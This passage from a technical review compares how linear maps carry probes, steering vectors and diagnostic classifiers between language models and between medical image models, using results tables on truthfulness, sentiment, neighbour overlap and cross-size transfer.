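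To steer a model, they added a vector to its activations from the last token of the prompt onward. They measured the effect on truthfulness as the change in the log-likelihood of the true answer relative to the most likely false one. For sentiment, they prompted the model with the start of a review followed by "Overall, the experience was" and measured the change in the log-odds of positive words such as "great" against negative ones such as "terrible".

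Steering a model more strongly usually has a larger effect, but it also disturbs everything else the model does. Sadeghi and Becker therefore compared all steering vectors at the same level of side effects, measured as the average change in next-token predictions on 200 unrelated sentences. Before the evaluation, they also decided to classify a carried probe or steering vector as strongly shared if it keeps at least 80% of the performance of the target model's own, and as weakly shared if it keeps less than 50%.

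### Fit and performance in the twelve comparisons

The maps' R² was between 0.48 and 0.70 on held-out neutral text, but fell to between 0.13 and 0.47 on the concept texts. The table gives the R² on the concept texts for both maps because carrying a probe from LLaMA to Qwen uses the map from Qwen to LLaMA, while carrying a steering vector from LLaMA to Qwen uses the map from LLaMA to Qwen.

| Concept | From → to | R², probe's map | √R² | Above-chance AUROC kept | R², steering map | Steering effect kept |
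|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | LLaMA → Qwen | 0.14 | 0.37 | 81% | 0.16 | 64% |
| | LLaMA → Gemma | 0.15 | 0.39 | 89% | 0.26 | 44% |
| | Qwen → LLaMA | 0.16 | 0.40 | 83% | 0.14 | 54% |
| | Qwen → Gemma | 0.13 | 0.36 | 88% | 0.25 | 53% |
| | Gemma → LLaMA | 0.26 | 0.51 | 91% | 0.15 | 62% |
| | Gemma → Qwen | 0.25 | 0.50 | 89% | 0.13 | 69% |
| Sentiment | LLaMA → Qwen | 0.24 | 0.49 | 89% | 0.33 | 93% |
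| | LLaMA → Gemma | 0.23 | 0.48 | 86% | 0.47 | 72% |
| | Qwen → LLaMA | 0.33 | 0.57 | 91% | 0.24 | 65% |
| | Qwen → Gemma | 0.28 | 0.53 | 91% | 0.37 | 70% |
| | Gemma → LLaMA | 0.47 | 0.69 | 91% | 0.23 | 70% |
| | Gemma → Qwen | 0.37 | 0.61 | 91% | 0.28 | 81% |

The square roots of R² are rough estimates of the pooled cosines between predicted and true activations, and they correspond to angles of 47° to 69°. They are rough because the maps have a ridge penalty and were not fitted on the concept texts. The true cosines may well be higher. For example, if a map's predictions are off by the same constant vector for every review, R² falls, but the differences between reviews are unaffected and AUROC does not change.

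The target models' own probes had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, and the shares in the table imply about 0.87 to 0.94 for the carried probes. The carried probes kept only 65 to 79% of the separation $d'$, which is still far more than one might expect from maps that miss most of the variance.

The transferred steering vectors kept 44 to 93% of their effect, which was less than the probe kept in 11 of 12 comparisons. R² did not predict which vectors would work. For truthfulness, the steering map with the highest R² (LLaMA to Gemma) kept the least of the effect, and the one with the lowest R² (Gemma to Qwen) kept the most.

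Sadeghi and Becker could classify only three of the twelve comparisons under their rules. Truthfulness from LLaMA to Gemma counts as sharing the probe but not the steering vector. Sentiment counts as sharing both from LLaMA to Qwen and from Gemma to Qwen. The other nine are inconclusive because the steering vector kept between 50 and 80% of its effect. No comparison could have counted as sharing neither, because that classification also required an R² on the concept texts of at least 0.8 times its value on neutral text, and the highest ratio was 0.67.

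Each of the three models takes part in eight of the twelve comparisons, so the comparisons are not independent, and "11 of 12" describes a pattern in only three models. A share of AUROC is also a different kind of quantity from a share of a steering effect. With $d'$ in place of AUROC, the probes are ahead in nine comparisons, including all six for truthfulness. The truthfulness results come from a single dataset, and the probes may depend on features specific to it.

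### Why the best probe is often a weak steering vector

The steering vectors in the table are differences between class means, $\Delta\mu$, while the probes also correct for the variation within each class. Sadeghi and Becker's probe formula is $(\Sigma_W+\lambda I)^{-1}\Delta\mu$. As the penalty $\lambda$ grows, the correction weakens and the probe's direction approaches that of the steering vector.

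Suppose the class means are 4 apart along one direction and 3 apart along another, and each class has a spread of 20 along the first and 1 along the second. The mean difference is $(4,3)$. Used as a probe, it has an AUROC of only 0.59, because the noise along the first direction is much larger than the signal. With $\lambda=0$, the formula divides each difference by its variance, which gives weights of $(0.01,\,3)$ and an AUROC of 0.98. The two vectors are 53° apart, so a push along the probe moves the activation only 60% as far in the direction of the mean difference as a push of the same length along the mean difference itself.

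Sadeghi and Becker tried 13 values of $\lambda$, plus the mean difference itself, and tested every direction for both probing and steering. For both concepts in all three models, probes worked best near $\lambda=\tau$, where $\tau$ is the average variance per dimension within the classes. At the mean difference, probe AUROC fell to between 0.60 and 0.89. Steering worked best between $10\tau$ and $316\tau$, much closer to the mean difference. Across ten layers per model, the best $\lambda$ was larger for steering than for probing in 59 of 60 cases.

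How much this matters depends on the concept and the texts. For truthfulness, the direction at $\lambda=\tau$ had 21 to 64% of the mean difference's effect. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the mean difference, but the probe was computed from much longer excerpts than the steering prompts. When both used the same short prompts, the direction at $\lambda=\tau$ had only 22 to 54% of the mean difference's effect. In Gemma, however, using the same prompt format for truthfulness made the direction at $\lambda=\tau$ 30% stronger than the mean difference, mainly because the mean difference became much weaker.

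A linear account, in which the model's behaviour responds only to the part of the push along the mean difference, explains most of the pattern. At the probe end of the family, the cosine with the mean difference was 0.25 to 0.46, and the limit on side effects allowed a push only 1.3 to 1.5 times as hard, too little to compensate. Across the 14 directions, the predicted effects correlated with the measured ones at 0.91 to 1.00. The predicted effects were too small in Gemma, and for sentiment in LLaMA and Qwen, so other parts of the push must matter there too.

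Neuroscientists met the same problem when they interpreted classifiers of brain activity. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2014), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, distinguish a classifier's weights from the activation pattern associated with what it detects. Multiplying the weights by the covariance of the activations gives the pattern. If $\lambda=0$ and the covariance is invertible, applying this to the probe's weights recovers a multiple of the mean difference.

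The mean difference $\Delta\mu$ also has a theoretical advantage when nobody knows how the later layers will use an activation. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, argues in a blog post that editing along it is optimal in the worst case. If a linear readout gives positive examples a higher average score than negative ones, its weights have a positive dot product with $\Delta\mu$. Adding $\Delta\mu$ therefore raises the score of every such readout. Adding a vector that points in any other direction lowers the score of at least one of them.

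Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, found a large gap between how well a probe reads Llama-2-7B's activations and how well it steers the model's output. They fitted probes that predict a person's year of birth from the activation at the end of the name. To test a probe, they replaced the activation's component along the probe's direction with the component from another person's activation, and checked whether the model's predicted decade moved to that person's. The squared error was 13.7 with no replacement and still 13.7 with a probe fitted by ordinary least squares, although that probe predicted the years of its training examples best. A ridge probe reduced the error to 7.1, and a direction trained directly to change the output reduced it to 6.4.

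Least squares fails here because, without a penalty, it magnifies chance correlations along directions that barely vary. The least-squares probe was 85° from the directly trained direction, and the ridge probe was 26° from it. Emneby and colleagues chose the ridge penalty by its effect on the model's output, and too large a penalty also made the result worse. A ridge probe whose penalty was chosen only for prediction might not steer the model as well.

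Probe weights also depend more than the mean difference does on which training examples are used. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* compares five versions of each probe, trained on different subsets of the questions. The median cosine between the two least similar versions was 0.82 in a LLaMA model and 0.84 in a Qwen model, compared with 0.99 in both models for the mean difference.

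### Why a map may damage steering vectors more

A carried probe loses accuracy only through prediction errors that affect its score, but a carried steering vector must point in a useful direction as a whole. Sadeghi and Becker rescale every carried vector to length one, so any component the map adds in a useless direction shrinks the useful component. In ten of the twelve comparisons, the cosine between the carried mean difference and the target's own was 0.53 to 0.81. Under the linear account, those cosines alone would produce losses of roughly the observed size.

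The gap may therefore come at least partly from the maps rather than from a difference in how the models represent a concept. Sadeghi and Becker note this caveat because the maps fit the concept texts much less well than neutral text. A map fitted on reviews might transfer the sentiment vectors better, but they did not test one.

The gap also depends on which steering vector is carried over. The carried direction at $10\tau$ steered the target more strongly than the carried mean difference in eight of twelve comparisons, including all six for sentiment. For sentiment, its effect was 63 to 85% as large as that of the target's own direction at $10\tau$. For truthfulness, it was nearly as large in three pairs and 40 to 50% as large in the other three.

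### The wrong rule and the orthogonal map

Probes and steering vectors need different transfer rules, and Sadeghi and Becker swapped the two as a control. Under the steering rule, probes kept 62 to 87% of their above-chance AUROC when transferred between LLaMA and Qwen or out of Gemma, but all four probes transferred into Gemma failed, keeping −10 to 17%. Steering vectors were damaged most when transferred out of Gemma. Under the probe rule, Gemma's mean differences kept −13 to 7% of the steering effect in the other two models, compared with 62 to 81% under the steering rule. The steering rule was better for steering in all twelve comparisons.

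These failures come from the rule, not the neutral text, because the same ridge maps work when used correctly. With an orthogonal map, both rules give the same vector, so the problem does not arise. Orthogonal maps fitted on the same texts carried probes about as well as ridge maps in ten comparisons, where the probes kept 80 to 95% of their above-chance AUROC. The exceptions were the two sentiment probes carried into Gemma. The probe from LLaMA kept 57%, compared with 86% through the ridge map, and the probe from Qwen kept 76%, compared with 91%.

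These orthogonal maps all have a condition number of exactly 1, yet the probes kept from 57 to 95%. The condition number therefore did not predict the two weak results. Sadeghi and Becker did not steer with the orthogonal maps, so it is unknown whether these maps would have narrowed the gap between probes and steering vectors.

### Steering vectors that point away from the target's own

The sentiment vectors from LLaMA and Qwen, once mapped into Gemma, had cosines of −0.17 and −0.02 with Gemma's own mean-difference vector. Mean differences computed from randomly permuted labels were at least as close to that vector. Yet the mapped vectors steered Gemma 72% and 70% as strongly as its own vector did.

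Gemma's mean difference describes the concept poorly. Its AUROC as a probe was only 0.60 for truthfulness and 0.63 for sentiment, so most of its length probably lies in directions that have little to do with either. A vector can then steer the model even if its cosine with the mean difference is negative, as the example with mean difference $(4,3)$ shows. If the model's behaviour depends only on the second entry, the vector $(-3,3)$ has a cosine of −0.14 with the mean difference but moves that entry by 0.71 per unit of length, compared with 0.60 for the mean difference.

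The other directions in the family support this explanation. Sadeghi and Becker carried sentiment directions with smaller $\lambda$ into Gemma and compared each with Gemma's own direction at the same $\lambda$. The cosine was positive, rising from 0.20 at the probe end to 0.50 for LLaMA and 0.64 for Qwen, and turned negative only at the mean difference. They conclude that their scores measure what a carried direction does in the target, not how close it is to the target's own direction.

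### A third concept, "unknown"

The gap was wider for questions that a model could not answer. Sadeghi and Becker gave each model 4,000 questions from PopQA, a set of factual questions on topics such as film directors and capitals, and allowed it to reply "I don't know". Each model answered every question six times, once by always choosing the most likely next token and five times by random sampling. A question counted as unknown to a model if none of its six answers was correct. The labels therefore differed between models, with only moderate agreement (Cohen's kappa of 0.56 to 0.65, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

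The carried probes nevertheless kept 89 to 96% of their above-chance AUROC and 82 to 92% of $d'$. This may be easier than it sounds, because the models declined to answer 57 to 78% of the questions, so the probes mostly separated questions a model would decline from questions it would answer correctly. A broad feature such as a question's obscurity could help with that in any model.

The steering test measured whether the vector made a model abstain on its uncertain errors. These were questions where none of the model's six answers (a first answer and five samples) was correct and at most two of the samples repeated the first answer. Steering with a model's own mean-difference vector raised abstention on these questions by 44 percentage points in LLaMA, 30 in Qwen and 18 in Gemma. Vectors carried over from another model kept 30 to 79% of that gain.

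Even these shares overstate how well the carried vectors work, because they do not subtract the effect of a random push. A random direction with the same side effect raised abstention by 7 points in LLaMA, 9 in Qwen and 1 in Gemma. The vector carried from LLaMA to Qwen raised it by 12 points, which is 40% of the effect of Qwen's own vector but only 3 points more than the random direction. After subtracting the random effect from both, as the probe scores subtract chance, the carried vector kept about 15% of the effect of Qwen's own vector.

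## Medical image models that share few neighbours but exchange classifiers

Researchers in medical imaging often train a diagnostic classifier on the final activation of a large image model. When a newer model replaces the old one, they normally have to retrain the classifier with new labels. Tayebi Arasteh, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision*, tested whether a linear map could avoid this. They compared 18 public image models with widths from 512 to 1,536. For a given chest radiograph, two models' lists of the ten most similar radiographs have fewer than one in common on average, yet classifiers moved between the models through a linear map lose almost none of their AUROC.

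### Counting shared neighbours

An image's nearest neighbours in a model are the images whose embeddings have the highest cosine similarity with its own. The mutual k-nearest-neighbour score (mKNN) is the share of an image's $k$ nearest neighbours that two models have in common, averaged over all $N$ images:

$$\text{mKNN}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{|N_k^A(i)\cap N_k^B(i)|}{k},$$

where $N_k^A(i)$ is the set of image $i$'s neighbours in model A. Suppose $k=3$, and the neighbours of one image are images 4, 7 and 9 in model A and images 2, 7 and 9 in model B. The overlap is 2/3. If a second image has no neighbours in common, the average for the two is 1/3.

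Huh and colleagues used this score to support their claim that models converge, because their first attempts with CKA had found only a very weak trend. They considered CKA too strict for their purpose, since it compares all pairs of inputs, not just close ones.

If two models' neighbours were random, they would share about $k/N$ of them, which is 0.004 for 10 neighbours among 2,500 images. The score also depends on $k$ and $N$ when the neighbours are not random. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) points out that it approaches 1 for any two models as $k$ approaches the number of images. With $k$ fixed at 10, the score falls as the collection grows, because more images are close enough to be among the 10 nearest. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues therefore set $k$ to 0.4% of the number of images. With this rule, the average score changed by at most 0.003 between 2,500 images and the full collections.

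They also compared each public model with an untrained network of the same general kind, which still had its random starting weights. On chest radiographs, the untrained network shared 3.6% of its neighbours with the public models, nine times the chance level, probably because even random weights tend to map images with similar pixels to similar vectors. The untrained network is therefore a stricter baseline than random neighbours.

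| Type of image | Images | Two public models | Public model and untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest radiographs | 20,000 | 0.092 | 0.036 |
| Tissue under a microscope | 20,000 | 0.301 | 0.131 |
| Skin lesions | 5,987 | 0.163 | 0.069 |
| Retinal photographs | 3,738 | 0.146 | 0.099 |
| Mammograms | 2,500 | 0.091 | 0.057 |

On 2,500 chest radiographs, the score for two public models was 0.091. The trained models clearly agreed more than the baseline did on every type of image except retinal photographs, where the confidence intervals overlapped.

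Some of the agreement comes from similar training. UNI and Phikon-v2 agreed most on chest radiographs, with a score of 0.245, and their developers had trained both on microscope images of tissue with the same published recipe. Larger models also agreed more with the others (a rank correlation of 0.575), but the correlation dropped to 0.274 and lost statistical significance when Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues held width constant. Gröger and colleagues had described the same effect of width.

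### Classifiers carried between the models

For each of the 306 ordered pairs of models, Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues treated one model as old and the other as new. They trained logistic regression classifiers on the old model's embeddings for 14 labels, such as pneumonia, fracture and "no finding". They fitted an unpenalised least-squares map from the new model's embeddings to the old model's, then applied the old classifiers to the mapped embeddings. Classifiers reused in this way are carried probes. Fitting the map requires only unlabelled radiographs that both models have processed.

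With 4,096 radiographs, the carried classifiers kept 0.987 of their AUROC on the old model. This ratio, called retention, does not subtract chance, so a classifier that fell from 0.76 to chance would still have a retention of 0.66. The models' average AUROC over the 14 labels ranged from 0.725 to 0.794. At 0.76, a retention of 0.987 means a drop to 0.750, which keeps 96% of the AUROC above chance and about the same share of $d'$. Sadeghi and Becker's carried probes kept less, but their maps came from Wikipedia sentences, whereas the maps here came from the same collection of radiographs as the test images.

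Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues show that classifiers can still work when neighbour overlap is low. They do not report the R² or cosine of their maps, so their results do not show how well the maps predicted the embeddings as a whole.

Fitting the maps on up to 25,000 radiographs raised retention to 1.017. Regression theory predicts this improvement. If the embeddings were normally distributed, a map with 1,024 inputs fitted on 4,096 radiographs would have a third more squared error on new radiographs than the best possible linear map. With 25,000, the excess would be 4%.

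The carried classifiers had an AUROC 0.011 higher than classifiers trained directly on the new model with up to 25,000 labels. Since a linear map can't add information, the direct training must have missed a better set of weights. This is plausible for rare findings such as "pleural other", which applies to about 2% of the radiographs and so gives fewer than 500 positive examples for fitting 512 to 1,536 weights. Carrying a classifier over probably removes some of the effect of its overfitted weights, because the map can't predict variation that exists only in the old model.

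Classifiers from TorchXRayVision, a small model trained on diagnostic labels, transferred worst. They lost AUROC on all 17 other models, with an average retention of 0.934. Since their original AUROC was 0.758, they kept roughly 81% of the part above chance. No model did badly at receiving classifiers, and the lowest average retention for a receiving model was 0.989.

Pairs of models that shared more neighbours lost less performance when they exchanged classifiers. Across the 153 unordered pairs, the rank correlation between mKNN and retention was 0.625, or 0.535 with chance subtracted from the AUROC. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues added this analysis after fixing their hypotheses, so it needs confirmation. Width may explain part of the correlation, since wider models tend to share more neighbours and also give the map more inputs. mKNN still seems to help predict which pairs will work best,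 but its low absolute value is a poor guide to whether a classifier will transfer at all.

### Dataset shortcuts, severity and side

A classifier could improve its score on the 14-label test by recognising which dataset a radiograph came from, because the six datasets differ in how common the findings are. Support devices such as pacemakers appear in 58% of the labelled radiographs from CheXpert, 30% of those from MIMIC-CXR and 2% of those from PadChest. Ranking the radiographs by dataset alone, in that order, would give an AUROC of about 0.74 for support devices. If two models both encode the dataset, a map between them could preserve that information along with information about the medical finding.

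A second test, on the TAIX-Ray dataset, is less open to this problem because all its images came from one hospital. The dataset contains bedside radiographs with structured reports on the presence, severity and side of each finding. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues used 50,000 of the radiographs and fitted new maps on the training part. The severity classifiers distinguished mild findings from more serious ones, and the laterality classifiers distinguished right-sided findings from left-sided ones of the same grade.

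| Task | AUROC on old model | AUROC through linear map | Share at least as good as direct training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence | 0.767 | 0.787 | 88% |
| Severity | 0.645 | 0.674 | 93% |
| Laterality | 0.730 | 0.705 | 42% |

The presence and severity classifiers lost no performance on average when transferred, so the dataset shortcut cannot explain the whole result. The laterality classifiers kept about 89% of their average AUROC margin over chance.

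At least some of the loss for laterality comes from the new models, not the maps. Classifiers trained directly on four of the models, three of which had chest radiographs in their training data, had a laterality AUROC of 0.90 to 0.92, compared with only 0.63 to 0.69 on the four general-purpose models trained on natural images. The AUROC of a transferred laterality classifier had a rank correlation of 0.73 with that of a classifier trained directly on the new model. In an example from Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues, transfer between two models that both encode side well caused no loss. A classifier for the side of atelectasis (a partly collapsed lung) had an AUROC of 0.893 on RAD-DINO and 0.915 after transfer to MedGemma.

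### Anchor images instead of a fitted map

Relative Representations, the anchor method used earlier for Llama and Mistral, describes each radiograph by its cosine similarities to a fixed set of anchor radiographs. It requires no fitting, but it did much worse here than the linear map. With 1,024 anchors, classifiers carried to the new model reached 0.866 of the AUROC of classifiers trained on that model's own anchor similarities, and 4,096 anchors raised this only to 0.880. The linear map's retention figure uses a different denominator, so the two methods' figures aren't directly comparable.

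The anchor method's AUROC was 0.023 higher than that of classifiers trained directly on the new model with 50 labels, but 0.009 lower than that of classifiers trained with 200 labels and 0.048 lower than that of classifiers trained with 1,000. On TAIX-Ray, the laterality classifiers fell from 0.680 to 0.572. The atelectasis classifier that transferred well through the linear map fell from 0.930 to 0.727 through the anchors.

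The anchor similarities kept most of the information in the embeddings. Classifiers trained on a model's similarities with 1,000 labels had an AUROC only 0.014 lower than those trained on its embeddings. The old weights failed because the similarities differ between models. All embeddings in the study have length one, so each similarity is a dot product with an anchor's embedding, and the conversion is a linear map that the anchors determine. Unlike a least-squares fit, a map with fixed anchors can't give more weight to a direction that the new model represents weakly.

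### How the training objective affects agreement

The public models differ in data, size and architecture as well as in training objective, so comparing them cannot isolate the cause of their agreement. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues therefore trained 101 further models under controlled conditions. On chest radiographs, they used five objectives:

- masked image modelling, which reconstructs an image after hiding 75% of its patches;
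- self-distillation, which trains a network to match a slowly updated copy of itself;
- image-image contrastive learning, which places two altered versions of one image closer together than different images;
- image-report contrastive learning, which matches a radiograph to its written report;
- label supervision, which predicts 13 findings.

Most models started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the random seed for training. Pairs of label-supervised chest models that differed only in this way shared 0.062 to 0.100 of their neighbours, compared with 0.411 to 0.802 for the other four objectives. Both the labels and the text used in image-report learning come from medical experts' reports, so clinical supervision in general does not explain the lower agreement.

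The next table compares the training objectives on chest radiographs. It gives the agreement between a small and a larger model trained with the same objective. The last column shows how much above-chance AUROC classifiers kept when they were moved, through anchor similarities, between models trained with the same objective, relative to classifiers trained on the new model's similarities.

| Objective | Shared neighbours | AUROC of small model | Above-chance AUROC kept |
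|---|---|---|---|
| Image-report contrastive | 0.497 | 0.825 | 60–63% |
| Image-image contrastive | 0.482 | 0.734 | 53% |
| Self-distillation | 0.423 | 0.782 | 60–63% |
| Masked image modelling | 0.354 | 0.776 | 54% |
| Label supervision | 0.057 | 0.797 | 60–63% |

Label-supervised models share by far the fewest neighbours, but they are the second most accurate and exchange classifiers at least as well as the others. Image-image contrastive models share many neighbours but have the lowest accuracy and exchange classifiers worst. Across all 595 pairs of these chest models, the rank correlation between agreement and retention was only 0.111 and not statistically significant. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues tested the controlled models only with anchors, so fitted maps, which gave better results, may not follow the same pattern.

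For image-image contrastive learning, changing the random seed reduced the overlap in neighbours more than changing the training patients did. Models trained on different patients shared 78.0% of their neighbours, while models trained with different seeds shared 59.4%.

The shared starting weights probably contribute to the high scores. Models started from random weights shared only 0.053 to 0.298 of their neighbours with pretrained models of the same objective, excluding label supervision. But the high scores are not simply inherited from the starting weights, since the trained models shared only 0.033 to 0.146 of their neighbours with the pretrained network they came from.

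Label supervision also gave the lowest agreement on microscope images, although the gap was smaller. Small and larger models shared 0.288 of their neighbours under label supervision and 0.403 to 0.435 under the other objectives. The researchers had decided in advance to attribute differences to the objective only if they exceeded the largest spread between seeds of any one objective. Four of the five settings met this rule. The exception was the larger models on microscope images, where one masked-image model agreed poorly with the other two. With only three seeds per objective, one unusual model can change the outcome.

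### Different scores, different rankings

Linear CKA, the Procrustes distance, representational similarity analysis (RSA) and RBF CKA rank the 153 pairs of public models differently from mKNN. RSA computes the distances between all pairs of images in each model, then takes the rank correlation between the two models' distances. RBF CKA replaces the dot products in linear CKA with similarities that decrease with distance.

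| Score | Rank correlation with mKNN, by type of image | Types on which public models beat the untrained network |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.71 to 0.86 | 5 of 5 |
| RSA | 0.40 to 0.87 | 4 of 5 |
| RBF CKA | 0.42 to 0.65 | 3 of 5 |
| Procrustes distance | −0.02 to 0.38 | 1 of 5 |

Trained models can thus appear to agree more than an untrained one under one score but not under another. Only a version of CKA restricted to image pairs that are neighbours in both models gave nearly the same ranking as mKNN, with correlations of 0.97 to 1.00.

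The Procrustes distance may stand out partly because Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues did not subtract the mean embedding before computing it. A large shared mean can then make the distance small, much as it inflates an uncentred cosine, even when the differences between images do not match. The evidence for an effect of the training objective comes only from neighbour-based scores, so it is unknown whether label-supervised models would look equally dissimilar under CKA or the Procrustes distance.

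### Why the classifiers work anyway

Two models can exchange a classifier while sharing few neighbours because a classifier can rely on a single direction, whereas a distance adds up differences in every direction. Suppose two models share one direction that encodes pneumonia, and each also has 100 directions of its own with the same variance. The shared direction then accounts for about 1% of the average squared distance between images. The squared distances in the two models have a correlation of about 0.01, so the models share hardly more neighbours than they would by chance. A pneumonia classifier carried from one model to the other still works as well as before, as in the earlier example of two networks that share only a concept.

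To check mKNN, Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues built two artificial models, each mixing a shared random representation with a private one. Neighbour overlap falls quickly even when the private part is moderate in size. With the 500 examples and ten neighbours they used, the overlap expected by chance is 0.020. If the shared and private parts have equal variance before mixing, the pooled cosine of the best linear map can be calculated from the mixing weights.

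| Weight of shared part | Weight of private part | Pooled cosine | mKNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.06 | 0.023 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.31 | 0.106 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.69 | 0.448 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.94 | 0.774 |

The medical models' maps may have much higher cosines than their mKNN suggests here, since real embeddings do not share every direction equally.

There is good evidence that distances in the real models depend heavily on things other than the findings. The source dataset alone accounted for 48% of the variation in how much the models agreed about different radiographs, the view (whether the X-rays passed from back to front or front to back) for 36%, and the findings for 10%. A linear classifier could also identify the scanner's manufacturer from the embeddings with 86% accuracy, compared with 32% for always guessing the most common one.

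Group size probably explains part of the dataset effect. Agreement was highest, at 33.4%, for children's radiographs from one dataset, which contributed 38 of the 2,500 images. If both models chose ten neighbours at random from the other 37, they would share 27% of them on average. For MIMIC-CXR, which contributed 971 images, the same calculation gives 1%, and the measured agreement was 7%. If both models encode the dataset, this narrows the candidates, but the order among hundreds of similar adult radiographs can still depend on details that the models do not share.

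Distances within a single model were also a poor guide to medical similarity. Radiologists judged which of two radiographs was clinically closer to a third, and no model's distances predicted their choices significantly better than chance. This held even in the 77 cases where only one of the two shared a labelled finding with the third radiograph, though a test on so few cases could have missed a modest effect.

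Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues offer a related explanation for the effect of label supervision. Predicting 13 findings constrains only the directions that separate those findings, whereas the other objectives constrain where each image lies relative to others or require the model to reconstruct its details. In small simulated networks, models trained to predict labels did agree less than models trained to reconstruct their input, even when the label depended entirely on the simulated signal. The researchers did not test the explanation in the medical models or measure how much of the embeddings' variance lies along the directions for findings, dataset and view. They showed directly that neighbour overlap is low and that classifiers transfer, but the idea that private high-variance directions explain this combination is an inference from the algebra and this indirect evidence.

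## Maps within and between model families

Language model developers often release a family of models in several sizes. These models usually share a tokenizer and most of their training data, so linear maps should work better within a family than between families, and experiments so far have found that they do. But maps within a family can lose some concepts almost completely, and the weakest result between families may be partly due to the experiment's method.

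### Maps between two sizes of one model

Chen and colleagues studied three pairs of models: Pythia-70M and 160M, GPT-2 small and medium, and Gemma-2-2B and 9B. For each pair, they trained a map up to the larger model, $T_\uparrow$, together with a map down to the smaller one, $T_\downarrow$. If $h_A$ and $h_B$ are the activations of the smaller and the larger model, the training minimises

$$\lVert T_\uparrow h_A-h_B\rVert^2+\lVert T_\downarrow h_B-h_A\rVert^2+\alpha\lVert T_\downarrow T_\uparrow h_A-h_A\rVert^2+\alpha\lVert T_\uparrow T_\downarrow h_B-h_B\rVert^2,$$

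with each term averaged over the entries of the vector. The first two terms are the prediction errors, and the last two are the round-trip penalty mentioned earlier. Chen and colleagues set $\alpha=1$ and used 180,000 passages of web text.

The maps were tested by running a text through the early layers of one model, mapping the activation to the other model, and letting that model's later layers predict the next token. The table gives the resulting loss, the average negative log-probability of the correct token, so lower is better.

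| Pair | Smaller model | Larger model | Small → large | Large → small | Large → small → large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 | 3.29 |
| GPT-2 small, medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 | 2.81 |
| Gemma-2-2B, 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 | 2.66 |

Mapping from the larger model to the smaller one raises the loss by 8 to 17% relative to the model that finishes the computation, and mapping from the smaller to the larger raises it by 11 to 39%. Some of this difference is unavoidable, because a computation that starts in the smaller model has less information to use. From GPT-2 small to medium, the loss is almost exactly the small model's own. But from Gemma-2-2B to 9B, the loss is far higher than the 2B model's own, so the combination fails to use information that the 2B model had.

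The difference in width explains only part of this. Sending the 9B model's activation through the 2B model's 2,304 dimensions and back raises the loss by 0.30, while starting from the 2B model's own activation raises it by 0.92. Most of the increase must come from differences in what the two models compute, or from relations between them that a linear map can't express. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (Chen, Merullo and colleagues, 2025), the conference version of the same work, describes the spaces of small and large models as "highly similar". That description fits the GPT-2 losses better than the Gemma losses.

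### What gets lost between sizes

Probes trained on the full activations of Pythia-70M worked on Pythia-160M without retraining. Their average accuracy over eight datasets was about the same as that of probes trained on Pythia-160M. The failures on code and language described earlier occurred with probes that used at most 50 sparse autoencoder features, so this limit may be part of the cause.

Chen and colleagues also moved whole autoencoders up to the larger models. An autoencoder's encoder measures how strongly each feature is present, and its decoder adds up the corresponding directions to rebuild the activation. The encoder's weights therefore move like probes, through the map down, and the decoder's directions move like steering vectors, through the map up. The rebuilt activations were much worse after the move:

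| Pair | Variance unexplained, smaller model | Variance unexplained after transfer to larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, 160M | 17% | 52% |
| GPT-2 small, medium | 11% | 39% |
| Gemma-2-2B, 9B | 21% | 42% |

The transferred autoencoders were still good starting points for training. For Pythia-160M, reaching about 90% explained variance took 30 to 50% less compute when training started from a transferred autoencoder rather than random weights. This figure includes the compute for the maps, about 1% of a full training run, but not for training the smaller model's autoencoder, which took about two thirds as much compute as training the larger one's. The method therefore saves compute only for someone who already has the smaller autoencoder or wants both.

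To find out which features transfer badly, Chen and colleagues had a language model rewrite sentences, keeping their structure but changing their content. They called a feature structural if it was active on every version of a sentence, and semantic otherwise. A feature for the last comma in a list, for example, would be structural. They then estimated how much each feature contributed to next-token predictions in GPT-2 small, and correlated this with the contribution of the transferred feature in GPT-2 medium. Structural features transferred fairly consistently, while many semantic features transferred very well and many very badly.

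The same split appeared when they moved steering vectors for 20 European languages between the two Gemma models. Each vector was meant to make a model answer English prompts in another language. In both directions, the transferred vectors produced the intended language in more than half of the responses for the same six languages: German, Spanish, French, Italian, Dutch and Portuguese. Most of the others failed. Some examples show the share of responses in the intended language:

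| Language | 2B, own vector | 2B, vector from 9B | 9B, own vector | 9B, vector from 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 81% | 79% | 85% | 83% |
| Swedish | 69% | 48% | 79% | 31% |
| Greek | 85% | 48% | 87% | 4% |
| Czech | 42% | 2% | 55% | 0% |
| French | 83% | 77% | 9% | 69% |

The map from the smaller model to the larger one fails most clearly for Greek. Both models have a direction that makes them answer in Greek, but the map doesn't take one to the other. The vectors worked better for languages that are more common in the web text that Chen and colleagues used to fit the maps, as the algebra predicts. If Greek hardly ever appears in that text, its direction contributes almost nothing to the squared error, so minimizing the error does little to make the map accurate for Greek. The two models may also represent rare languages less similarly than common ones, and the experiment can't separate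 the two explanations.

Percentages of "native" performance can make any map look good when the target model's own vector works poorly. In the French row, the transferred vector did more than seven times as well as the 9B model's own vector, which barely worked.

### Small to large and large to small

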